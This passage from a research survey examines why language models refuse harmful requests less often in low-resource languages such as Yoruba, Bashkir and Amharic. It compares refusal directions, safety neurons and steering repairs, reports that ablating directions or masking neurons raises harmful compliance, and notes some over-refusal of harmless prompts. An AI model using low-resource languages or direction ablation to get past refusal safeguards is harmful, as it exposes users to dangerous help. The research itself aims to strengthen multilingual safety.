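| German | 0.218 | 3.5% | 0.241 | 13.5% | 0.288 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% | 0.196 | 14.9% | 0.283 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% | 0.214 | 21.0% | 0.276 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% | 0.288 | 74.0% | 0.230 | 56.6% |

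Gemma-2-9B fits the explanation, since its compliance with harmful requests rises at every step as the separation between harmful and harmless prompts falls. Llama-3.1-8B does not fit, because it separates the two better in Yoruba than in German, yet complies with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same mismatch in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues reply that harmful prompts in Yoruba form a compact group, which raises the silhouette score even though the group isn't far from the harmless prompts. If so, the score is a poor measure of the separation their explanation depends on.

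Harmful and harmless requests could also produce clearly different signals that fall on the same side of the refusal threshold. Suppose again that a model refuses when a signal exceeds 5. If harmful Yoruba requests produce a signal of 4 and harmless ones a signal of 1, the signal distinguishes the two, but the model refuses neither.

In another experiment that fits this idea, Wang and colleagues computed the refuse-comply contrast for harmful requests, which is a model's average activity when it refused them minus its average when it answered. They added this contrast to the model's activity as it processed requests it had previously answered, in six languages that did not include Yoruba. Each model then refused at least 75% of these requests in every language tested. Some of these percentages may rest on very few requests, since Gemma-2-9B had answered only about eight of the 572 in German.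 Still, the results suggest that many failures to refuse outside English occur because the activity is too weak to trigger refusal.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only really low-resource language in that study, so its results might not apply to other low-resource languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. Belarusian is closely related to Russian. Bashkir is a Turkic language with about a million native speakers, mostly in Russia. Tajik is very similar to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. The first row of the table shows compliance before any intervention, and each other row shows compliance after removing a refusal direction derived from one language.

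| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

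The numbers in brackets correct for a ceiling effect. When a model already complies with 87.9% of requests, its compliance can rise by at most 12.1 percentage points. Ivanova therefore divides the change in compliance by the largest possible increase, (after − before) / (1 − before). For the English direction and Bashkir requests, this is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879), or 0.81. The English direction thus removed about four fifths of the few refusals in Bashkir, though compliance rose by less than 10 points.

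The correction matters most for Bashkir's own direction. Removing that direction lowered the model's compliance with Bashkir requests from 87.9% to 72.2%, though the 72.2% alone could be mistaken for a large increase. The model refused about 90 more of the 572 requests, which is too many to be chance. The removal may have disturbed the model's Bashkir, leading the automatic judge to count some confused replies as refusals.

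Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any of the languages. This seems right for Bashkir but overstated for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian. Ivanova treats the Belarusian direction's effect on Tajik as a successful transfer, but the Tajik direction had a larger corrected effect on Belarusian (0.63 versus 0.56).

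The correction is also unstable when the model refuses few requests before the intervention. In Tajik, it refused only 46 of 572, so six more or fewer refusals would change the corrected effect by 0.13, which is as large as the effect of the Belarusian direction on Bashkir.

Negative values are even harder to interpret, because they can go far below −1. If compliance in Tajik fell from 92% to zero, the formula would give −11.5. Bashkir's −1.30 therefore doesn't represent a larger effect than the English direction's 0.81. The Bashkir result is clearer when stated as a fall in compliance of 18% of its starting value.

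The same reasoning applies to the experiments in which Ivanova added the English direction. Compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, a drop of about 53% of the starting rate in each language. Yoruba showed a similar drop of 52% when Wang's team added the English direction to Gemma-2-9B. By this measure, adding the direction was about equally effective in all three languages, although Ivanova describes the effect in Tajik as the weakest. The comparison with Yoruba is only weak evidence because it involves two different models.

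The English direction therefore affects refusal in Bashkir, but the Bashkir direction hardly affects refusal in English. If the two languages used completely separate systems, the English direction would have little effect in Bashkir either. A better explanation may be that a refusal direction is hard to measure in a language where the model seldom refuses. Before computing their averages, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse, and Ivanova followed their procedure. In Bashkir this would leave few prompts, and perhaps unusual ones, so the average could reflect their peculiarities more than refusal.

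The earlier results for Yoruba support this explanation. A refusal direction extracted from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B but somewhat better in Gemma-2-9B, the model that refused most often in Yoruba.

In Ivanova's model, separation was a better guide to safety. Ranking the languages by their silhouette scores for separation gives nearly the same order as ranking them by compliance rate. The scores were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. But these results come from one model, and nobody fluent in Bashkir or Tajik checked the translations. Ivanova relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about the Bashkir. Some of the requests may have been hard to understand.

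### African languages with different directions

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found almost no similarity between the English refusal direction and those of four African languages. They used literal translations of harmful prompts, corrected by native speakers, and versions adapted to local culture. For Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili in versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the cosine similarities with English were between about −0.15 and 0.14, except for Swahili in Llama, which was 0.46.

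They also calculated how much of the English direction each language retained, by dividing r(English) · r(other) by r(English) · r(English). The result was 27% for Swahili in Llama and below 10% everywhere else. This measure depends on the lengths of the two directions as well as the angle between them. The Swahili direction had a cosine similarity of 0.46 with the English one, so 27% means it was only about 59% as long. Even a perfectly parallel direction of that length would have scored 59%.

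Oppong and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm, at least for these languages. But the models hardly ever refused in these languages (the average probability of a standard refusal was about 1%), so the directions may be unreliable for the same reason as Bashkir's. The main comparison also uses the same layer for every language. Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction was almost exactly at right angles to the English one in the layer that gave the best English direction, but more similar to it in later layers. For Tajik, the similarity was highest in earlier layers.

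The literal and culturally adapted prompts gave very similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95. Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models understand the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. That may be true, but the high similarity is weak evidence for it, because both calculations subtract the same average for harmless prompts, and any peculiarity of those prompts would make the two directions look alike. Oppong and colleagues didn't remove or add any of the directions, and they accept that their evidence is only correlational.

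Differences between models may explain some of the disagreement. *When Safety Speaks a Language* reports that refusal is universal across languages in some model architectures, but not in those whose features for harmless prompts depend more on language than their features for harmful prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because studies on both sides tested Llama and Qwen models. The choice of languages probably matters more, since the directions that transfer well come from languages in which the model already refuses most harmful requests.

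### Shared directions and shared circuits

Two languages could share a refusal direction perfectly and still use different circuits, meaning different sets of connected components. Many heads, neurons and experts can add to a direction, and many others can respond to it. For example, one group of heads could signal harm along this direction in English and a completely different group in Korean. Removing the direction from the residual stream erases all these contributions at once, so it doesn't show which components made them. The removal experiments are therefore good evidence against completely separate systems, but they don't distinguish a single shared system from a shared core with separate routes for each language.

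In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and Indian languages with 128 experts in each of its later layers. Its languages seem to share a direction from harmless to harmful prompts, but not all the experts associated with harm. In a middle layer, the direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the five Indian languages tested, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. For each language and layer, they also listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harm. In the same middle layer, the Jaccard overlap between English and the Indian languages was 0.43, or about six experts in common. In the last layer it was only 0.03, no better than chance. The overlap fell in the same way in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model.

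These lists are based on correlation, so they don't show that the model needs the experts to refuse. If no expert in the last layer responded much to harm, the ten highest correlations would be mostly noise, and the lists would differ even if the languages used the same circuit. But when Kompella and Mahajan looked for experts that distinguished between kinds of harm, the overlap in the last layer was about three times what chance would give. The method can therefore detect some sharing there, which makes the noise explanation less likely.

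Different directions can also work through the same circuit. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used three methods to compute refusal directions for the same layer of two small models. The directions had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers then traced which connections between later components carried each direction's effect to the model's output. The circuits overlapped by about 90%, and a circuit found with one direction also reproduced most of the effect of another. The researchers could trace only what happened after the point where they added the direction, so the components that produce the signal might still differ.

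Cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove whether two languages share a circuit, whether it is low, as for Hausa and English, or high, as for Thai and English. The removal experiments do show that, in languages where these models usually refuse, refusal depends on activity along much the same direction. To find out whether the same components produce that activity, researchers have to remove the neurons, heads or experts that matter for refusal in one language and measure the effect on refusal in the others.

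## Where refusal fails in low-resource languages

To refuse a harmful request in Yoruba, a model must recognise the harm, the recognition must be strong enough to trigger a refusal, and the model must then write the refusal. If any step fails, the model doesn't refuse, and its refusal rate doesn't show which step failed. The refusal directions of the last section don't separate the first two steps either. They run from harmless prompts to harmful ones. In English, a model nearly always answers the harmless prompts and refuses the harmful ones, so the directions could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

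### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished how a model represents harm from how it represents refusal by studying harmful prompts that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. A chat model receives the user's instruction followed by a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At the last token of the instruction, the model's representations of the harmful prompts it answered were closer to those of other harmful prompts. At the last fixed token, they were closer to those of the harmless prompts it answered. The model thus seems to represent harm at the end of the instruction and its decision whether to refuse a few tokens later. Leaving out the fixed tokens made models refuse harmful instructions much less often, which suggests that the decision often forms at those tokens.

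Zhao's team then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, and a second direction, from accepted to refused prompts, at the end of the fixed tokens. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the team could not distinguish their effects from refusals alone. They asked the models whether a request, such as one for a cake recipe, could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the second direction generally left it at "No".

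Zhao and colleagues conclude that the second direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. But "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the direction may just favour negative words. Their own example of a plainly harmful request supports this reading, because the second direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". In the discussion of an online version, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, they accept that the direction may work superficially, by prompting the words of a refusal. The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing, since a model is unlikely to refuse by saying "Certainly".

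### Harm that stays below the threshold

Aziz and colleagues looked for the same gap between recognition and refusal in languages with little training text. They extended the requests used by Wang's team to 23 languages and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. High-resource languages had more than 1% of the archive, and low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) had less than 0.1%. Refusal of harmful requests averaged 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The table shows the rates for each model.

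| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Lowest single language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 54.9% (Burmese) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 9.8% (Amharic) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 4.4% (Amharic) |

The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still distinguished between requests to some extent. The exception was Yoruba, where Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so most of its refusals there probably had little to do with harm.

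To find out whether the models still recognised harm, Aziz and colleagues computed a single direction from harmless to harmful prompts using all ten high-resource languages together. Removing it from a middle layer cut refusal in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-7B and to below 15% in the other two models, so refusal depended on it. They then scored each prompt in the other languages by how far it lay along this direction. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and all were far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, including languages where the model rarely refused.

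An invented example shows how harm can stay detectable while refusal fails. Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's score exceeds 5, and that scores have a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Language | Average harmful score | Average harmless score | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 0 | 98% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
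| Low-resource language | 4.5 | 0 | 37% | under 0.1% | 98% |

Harmful prompts in the low-resource language score 4.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so their mean is a third of a standard deviation below the refusal threshold of 5. If the scores are normally distributed, only 37% of harmful prompts would exceed the threshold. A harmful prompt would still score higher than a harmless one 98% of the time, because the gap between them averages 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2.12 (1.5 × √2). The scores therefore contain nearly all the information needed to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model misses most harmful prompts because its threshold is suited to English.

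The real scores followed much the same pattern. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average in all three models, though most still scored above harmless ones. When Aziz and colleagues added increasing amounts of the direction to Qwen2.5-7B's activity, refusal rose in every language group, but it peaked at a larger amount in the low-resource ones.

However, a high AUC doesn't prove that a model recognises harm. The harmful prompts came from collections of malicious requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A direction that only separated crime from everyday topics would rank most of these prompts correctly. A harder test would use harmless prompts on the same subjects as the harmful ones, such as asking how to recognise fraud instead of how to commit it.

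Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, come closer to that test. They took 385 harmful prompts, made a harmless version of each by replacing only the harmful phrases, and translated both into 17 other languages. They then trained a simple classifier on three models' internal activity in each language. Its AUC was at least 0.85 in high- and middle-resource languages, including several in which the models usually complied. But in Yoruba and Zulu it fell towards chance in the late layers. In Guaraní, a South American language, scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped almost completely at every depth.

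The stricter test supports Aziz and colleagues in languages such as Hindi and Turkish but not in Yoruba. Both studies may be right about Yoruba if the model's middle layers contain enough information in that language to tell a request about a crime from a request for a recipe, but not enough to tell a harmful request from a similar harmless one. The finer distinction matters to users because a model that can't make it has to either refuse a worried customer or help a fraudster.

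### Moving the threshold with a few examples

If the only fault is a threshold that suits English, there are two simple ways to correct it. In the invented example, adding 3.5 to every score in the low-resource language would raise the average harmful prompt to 8, and the model would again refuse 98% of harmful prompts. But harmless prompts would then average 3.5, and the model would refuse 16% of them. A better way is to classify each prompt first, with a cutoff of 2.25, halfway between the two original averages, and add 3.5 only to scores above it. The model would then refuse 93% of harmful prompts and 7% of harmless ones.

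Aziz and colleagues built a repair of this second kind. Their classifier uses ten directions obtained from the ten high-resource languages, and they calibrate it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The method adds the shared direction to the model's activity when the classifier labels a prompt harmful, and removes that direction when it labels a prompt harmless. The model's weights don't change. The table gives the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

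| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| Repair using high-resource languages only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Repair with 64 target-language examples | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

With the 64 examples, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%, so the gap between the two rates grew from 34.0 to 54.5 points. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed. With the same data, two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, produced gaps of only 33.6 and 6.8 points. Both are below the unmodified models' 34.0, so the gain of about 20 points over those models is more useful than a comparison with CAST or AdaSteer.

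Llama-3.1-8B got worse when the classifier was trained only on high-resource languages. Perhaps the classifier labelled too many harmful prompts harmless, and the method then removed what little signal those prompts had.

The repair doesn't depend on Google Translate, since it also worked on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three related languages. Refusal rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma-2-9B and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama-3.1-8B.

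The requests that the models still didn't refuse show that a misplaced threshold is only part of the problem. In Gemma-2-9B, the classifier had missed 93.7% of these requests, so a better classifier would probably help. In Qwen2.5-7B, it had caught 67.8% of them, but the model didn't refuse even with the direction added. In Amharic, the most extreme case, the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful prompts, but for 52.1% of all harmful prompts the direction was added and the model still didn't refuse.

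The paper's title attributes the failures to action rather than representation, a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The paper concludes only that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures. The automatic judge was also instructed to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language replies as non-refusals, so some failures, including some of Qwen2.5-7B's in Amharic, may be neither compliance nor refusal.

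### From recognition to refusal in Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan traced the process further, from recognising harm to writing the refusal. In Sarvam-30B, the harm directions are nearly parallel across languages, with a similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. The English direction is longer, though, at 37.4 units compared with 22 to 25 for the others. Harmful prompts therefore shift the model's activity further in English, much as in the threshold example.

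Kompella and Mahajan also computed the refuse-comply contrast at the point where the model gives its verdict. It was almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in any layer. The contrast grew from 2.2 units in layer 4 to 81.7 in layer 18, the last. They infer that the model detects harm in the middle layers and writes the refusal in the late ones. Some of the late contrast must reflect the different words of a refusal and an answer. This fits their interpretation but makes the near-perpendicular result less surprising.

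A direction can cause refusal even if it doesn't point towards refusal itself, because later components can respond to one direction by writing along another. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction once, in layer 10, refusal words became about five times as likely in predictions read from that layer, but the effect had disappeared by the last layer. When they added it at every token the model generated, Sarvam-30B refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. Refusal in this model seems to build up over many tokens.

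Adding the refuse-comply contrast worked in at most one of five attempts. This conflicts with the results of Wang's team, who used such a contrast to restore at least 75% of refusals in every language they tested. Five attempts are too few to settle the matter, and the models also differ. Before answering, Sarvam-30B reasons at length, mostly in English script, even when the conversation is in an Indian language. That may explain part of the similarity between languages, since the model may always decide in English whether to refuse.

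### Different experts in the last layer

Kompella and Mahajan suggest that the gap between languages arises in the late layers. They base this on lists of ten harm-related experts for each language. The overlap between the English and Indian-language lists fell from 0.43 in layer 11 to 0.03 in the last layer.

If each language's ten experts were chosen at random from the 128, each expert on the English list would have a 10 in 128 chance of also being on the Hindi list. The two lists would then share 0.78 experts on average and together contain 20 − 0.78, or 19.22, different experts. Their overlap would be about 0.78 / 19.22, or 0.04, and Kompella and Mahajan's random comparison gave 0.041. An overlap of 0.03 means that most pairs of lists share one expert or none.

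If each language relies on different experts to write a refusal, refusals could fail in one language without failing in others, even with a shared core. So far this is only a possibility, because Kompella and Mahajan did not remove one language's experts and check whether only that language's refusals got worse.

Kompella and Mahajan estimated how much each component contributes to refusal words. The experts in the last layer pushed towards refusal, and the attention heads in the same layer pushed against it. Ahmad and colleagues found similar opposition between components in models that judged whether statements were true. Kompella and Mahajan then tried several ways of restoring refusal, shown in the table. The shared expert in the table processes every token. A relative perplexity of 1.00 would mean that the model predicts ordinary text as well as before.

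| Change to the model | Previously answered harmful requests now refused | Perplexity relative to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Add the harm direction for every token | 65% | Not measured |
| Halve the last layer's attention output | 54% | 1.09 |
| Cut that output to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the last layer's expert output | 50% (three of six) | 2.16 |
| Triple the last layer's shared expert | 0% | 23.7 |
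| Edit eight selected attention heads | 3% | 1.01 |

Weakening the opposition to refusal was fairly effective and did little damage to the model, which refused only one of 35 harmless requests afterwards. Strengthening the experts damaged the model's writing, and the three apparent successes after doubling their output were degraded text rather than clean refusals. Editing individual heads did no better than leaving the model unchanged. These side effects may differ in Hindi or Tamil, because the perplexity test used English Wikipedia articles. Kompella and Mahajan also tested the changes on different sets of requests, so small differences between the results mean little.

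Kompella and Mahajan checked the account on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 28% in the Indian languages. It also had late experts that pushed towards refusal and attention that pushed equally hard against it. Weakening that attention didn't affect perplexity, but they don't report the resulting refusal rate. Strengthening the experts raised refusal by 24 percentage points, to 59%, and perplexity by 20%. Strengthening them further made the output incoherent. The opposing components therefore aren't unique to Sarvam-30B. The version of Qwen3-30B-A3B they used doesn't reason before answering, so this test can't confirm that refusal builds up while a model writes.

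### Replies that neither help nor refuse

A model with a poor command of Yoruba may recognise harm and still fail to write an intelligible refusal. It may also fail to help with a harmful request because it can't write a useful answer. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) call this second failure incidental non-assistance and report many cases of it. They had xAI's Grok 3 generate scenarios set in African countries, with safe and unsafe prompts for each, then machine-translated the prompts into ten African languages and had native speakers review the translations. GPT-5.6 Sol graded each reply separately for safety and language quality, and the researchers converted both scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

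| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Much of this field's evidence about model internals comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which could barely write in these languages and scored 44 points lower on safety in them than in English. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only two points lower. The judge may have favoured it, since both come from OpenAI, but Gemini 3.6 Flash also scored only five points lower. Results from small open models probably exaggerate the problem in the commercial models most people use.

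Many replies from small models that appear safe are not genuine refusals. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 replies in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had labelled non-harmful, from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while in 51.5% the model talked about the language instead of the request or produced unusable text. Among models with 27 to 31 billion parameters and commercial models, genuine refusals made up at least 70% in every language. Size made a similar difference when Faruna added an English refusal direction. In a hand-checked sample, 92% of Llama-3.1-70B's apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were real, whereas the smaller models mostly replied that they were unsure of the language.

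Benchmarks can err in opposite directions on the same reply. If a model answers a harmful Amharic request with nonsense, a test that looks for harmful content will count the reply as safe, whereas Aziz and colleagues' judge will count it as a failure to refuse. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, avoids this by counting off-target and incoherent replies separately. Harmful answers alone didn't track a language's resources well, but when the benchmark also included off-target and incoherent replies, languages with fewer resources clearly did worse.

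### Languages, models or measures

Oppong and colleagues' study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili seems to contradict Aziz and colleagues, because harmful prompts in these languages mostly kept less than 10% of the English refusal direction. The two studies share two models and two languages, so their results can be compared directly. In the table, the refusal rates come from Aziz and colleagues, and the cosine similarities, which are for literal translations, come from Oppong and colleagues.

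| Model and language | Harmful requests refused | Similarity to the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 38.6% | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 22.9% | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Amharic | 9.8% | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Amharic | 4.4% | −0.04 |

The conflict remains in Swahili and Amharic, so the choice of languages can't explain it. The choice of models can't explain it either, though both choices affect how often refusal fails. Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, nearly four times Qwen2.5-7B's rate, so the amount of Swahili text online can't fully explain the failures.

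The studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Oppong and colleagues tested whether two directions were parallel, while Aziz and colleagues tested whether one direction ranked prompts correctly. Suppose that harm shifts a model's activity by (10, 0) in English and (1, 7) in Twi. The cosine similarity is only 0.14, and the shift along the English direction is 10% as large in Twi. But if harmful and harmless Twi prompts each vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.3, the small shift is still enough to rank 99% of harmful-harmless pairs correctly.

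This doesn't work for the negative figures. In Amharic, a negative similarity means that harmful prompts lay less far along the English direction than harmless ones, on average. Ranking prompts by that direction should then usually do worse than chance, but Aziz and colleagues found that it did well above chance in every language. The choice of layer might explain the conflicting results in Llama-3.1-8B, where one study used layer 10 and the other layer 16. In Qwen2.5-7B, the studies used layers 15 and 16, which should be too close to matter much.

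The harmless prompts are a more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language. Oppong and colleagues took their English prompts from a safety dataset, their Hausa, Amharic and Swahili prompts from a collection of instructions, and their Twi prompts from a set of parallel translations. If the English harmless prompts were mostly questions and the Twi ones mostly statements, the Twi direction would partly reflect the difference between statements and questions. It would then differ from the English direction even if the model represented harm identically in both languages. Repeating the analysis with translated harmless prompts would be an easy test.

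Oppong and colleagues' results on other measures were also less uniform. They trained a classifier on English prompts and applied it to prompts in the African languages. In Mistral, it often labelled harmful Swahili prompts unsafe, even though the Swahili and English directions pointed in slightly opposite ways. They rightly treat this as partial evidence that some information about harm carries over between languages.

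The paper's evidence that the models understand the requests but don't connect them to refusal is weaker. It cites a reply in which Mistral agrees to a harmful request in Swahili, and says the model clearly understood the language and the intent. But according to the note printed beside that reply, the model had only limited understanding of the request. Native speakers also found that Qwen2.5 produced badly corrupted Amharic and mistook Twi for Wolof. In such cases the model probably failed to read the request or to write the reply properly, and a weak refusal signal between those two steps would be unsurprising.

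Together, the measures explain most of the disagreement, and differences between languages probably explain some of the rest. In languages like Hindi, harm is usually detectable, but the signal is too weak to trigger refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, Ifebi and colleagues' results on matched prompts suggest that the models recognise harm poorly. The same may well be true of Twi, given how badly the models handled it.

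Neurologists face a similar problem in telling whether a patient has lost words or only access to them. A.D.'s case was persuasive evidence of lost access because her languages came back without relearning. The nearest equivalent for a model is a refusal that returns without any change to its weights. By that standard, Aziz and colleagues' repair is good evidence of failed access, because the models refused many more harmful requests while still answering most harmless ones. If they had refused everything, the repair would have shown only that they could produce refusals. The comparison is imperfect because a classifier trained by the researchers made part of the decision. Even with that help, Qwen2.5-7B failed in Amharic, and it's unclear whether it lacks a link from harm to refusal in Amharic or just doesn't know enough Amharic to write a refusal.

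## How far safety neurons and features overlap across languages

Refusal directions don't show which components produce them, so researchers list the neurons or features linked to refusal in each language, count how many the lists share, and then disable the shared ones. The four neuron studies below have an author in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

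### Neurons that a language has in common with English

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for safety neurons in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They define a neuron as one row or column of the weights in a layer's attention heads. They scored each neuron by how much the model's output changed when they switched it off, averaged across prompts. In every layer, they listed the top-scoring 3% of neurons for 802 harmful requests paired with refusals, and the top 3% for 1,000 ordinary requests paired with normal answers. A language's safety neurons are those on its harmful-request list but not on its ordinary-request list.

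Subtracting the ordinary list from the harmful list removes most of it, because most neurons that matter for refusing also matter for answering. In Qwen3-8B, the harmful list contained 94.2% of the ordinary list in English and 90.8% in Bengali. If both lists have the same length, as a common 3% cutoff implies, 5.8% of the harmful list remains in English and 9.2% in Bengali. Bengali would then have more safety neurons than English. But Zhang and colleagues report that languages with more safety neurons are safer, and they attribute weak refusal in other languages to having too few. These findings can't both be right unless the lists differed in length.

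The masking experiments, which set the chosen neurons to zero, don't depend on those counts. Zhang and colleagues masked all of each language's safety neurons, and separately only its shared neurons (those also in the English set). The table shows compliance rates, which they call attack success rates, on two multilingual sets of harmful requests.

| Model and test | Full sets masked (seven languages) | Shared neurons masked (six languages, without English) |
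|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 15.6% → 41.5% | 18.1% → 27.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 19.9% → 52.4% | 22.1% → 34.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 30.2% → 67.0% | 34.3% → 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 31.5% → 67.5% | 35.1% → 40.7% |

Masking the same number of random neurons never changed compliance by more than three points, so the safety neurons do affect compliance, and the shared ones affect it in languages other than English.

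The table doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that masking the shared neurons has an effect comparable to masking the full sets. Only the full-set average includes English, but that can't account for the gap. Even if masking the full sets made Qwen3-8B answer every English request in AdvBench-x, the other six languages would need to average (7 × 41.46 − 100) / 6, or 31.7%, to give the overall average of 41.5%. They averaged 27.6% when only the shared neurons were masked. The same calculation for Llama gives at least 61.5%, compared with 40.7%. Masking the shared neurons thus had at most 70% of the full effect in Qwen and 23% in Llama, and probably a good deal less.

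The shared sets are also smaller, so each shared neuron might still matter more than each unshared one. Testing that would require masking an equal number of unshared safety neurons in the same languages, which Zhang and colleagues didn't do.

Their definition also misses neurons that other languages share with each other but not with English. Suppose the safety neurons are numbers 1 to 4 in English, 3 to 7 in Bengali and 4 to 8 in Nepali. Bengali shares two neurons with English and four with Nepali. The definition counts neurons 5, 6 and 7 as specific to Bengali, although Nepali uses them too. Zhang and colleagues treat English as a hub through which other languages reach the model's safety mechanism, but a method that compares languages only with English would make it look like a hub whether or not it was one.

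### Training only the English safety neurons

Every shared neuron is by definition an English safety neuron, so Zhang and colleagues reasoned that training the English set should help all languages. They translated the 802 requests and refusals and trained three models on them, changing only the English safety neurons, which make up 0.5% to 0.6% of the parameters. The table gives average compliance on MultiJail.

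| Training | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 19.9% | 31.5% |
| English safety neurons | 1.6% | 8.8% | 2.2% |
| Equally many random neurons | 5.1% | 19.5% | 13.1% |
| All weights | 8.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% |

The targeted training did at least as well as training all the weights. It also left scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics nearly unchanged, whereas training all the weights cut Gemma's knowledge score from 79.0 to 12.9. But in Gemma and Llama, training random neurons achieved about three fifths of the improvement, so much of it came from the translated examples rather than the choice of neurons. Qwen was the only model in which the choice of neurons accounted for nearly all the improvement.

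When Zhang and colleagues used only English examples, Gemma's compliance rose to 23.5%, which is odd for a model trained on refusals. Their comparison with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights, is also unreliable because it lists identical compliance rates for Gemma and Llama on both tests, to two decimal places. At least one pair is probably a copying error.

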